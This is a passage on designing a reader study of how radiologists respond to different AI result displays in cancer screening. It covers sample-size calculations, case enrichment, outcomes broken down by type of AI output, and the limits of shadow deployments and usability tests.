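Each reader sees every case once, so nobody can remember an earlier answer. The researchers should randomly assign readers to groups and vary the order of the four blocks within each group. Readers should also practise with every format beforehand.

The number of AI errors limits what such a test can show. Suppose the AI is wrong on 10% of cases, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 30% to 20% in how often experts follow wrong advice. By a standard calculation, they need about 290 readings of cases the AI got wrong for each format. Each reader in the plan above sees only five such cases per format, so the test would need about 58 readers. If every reader instead read all 200 cases in all four conditions, 15 readers would be enough, but each would need four sessions at least four weeks apart. Both figures assume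 that the readings are independent, so they are rough.

Adding more AI errors would let the test use fewer cases, but it could lead readers to distrust the AI. Some enrichment is unavoidable in screening because missed cancers are rare. If 6 women in 1,000 have cancer and the AI detects 90% of them, it will miss fewer than one cancer per 1,000 women. Researchers could run the main test on an enriched set, then retest the two best displays on a set with far fewer cancers to see whether the result holds.

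An overall accuracy figure isn't enough to choose a display. The results should be separate for each kind of AI output:

| AI result | What to measure with each display and without AI |
|---|---|
| Marks a real abnormality | How often the expert reports it, in the right place |
| Misses a real abnormality | How often the expert still finds it |
| Marks something harmless | How often the expert orders a needless test |
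| Correctly marks nothing | How often the expert raises a false alarm, and the reading time |

A hospital can use these separate figures to estimate how a display would perform with its own software and patients. Suppose a display raises detection of marked cancers by 5 percentage points and lowers detection of unmarked ones by 10. Overall detection would rise by 3.5 points at a hospital whose AI marks 90% of cancers, but fall by 1 point at a hospital whose AI marks only 60%.

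The researchers should also ask experts what they would do next, because wrong advice can change a patient's treatment without changing the diagnosis. They should ask which display the experts prefer, but shouldn't use those preferences to choose the best one.

Some common tests can't replace this. In a shadow deployment, the software runs on real patients' cases without showing its results to the doctors treating them. This can measure the AI's accuracy at that hospital, but not how doctors respond to its display. A usability test can show whether radiologists understand a score, but a radiologist who understands it perfectly may still follow it when it is wrong.
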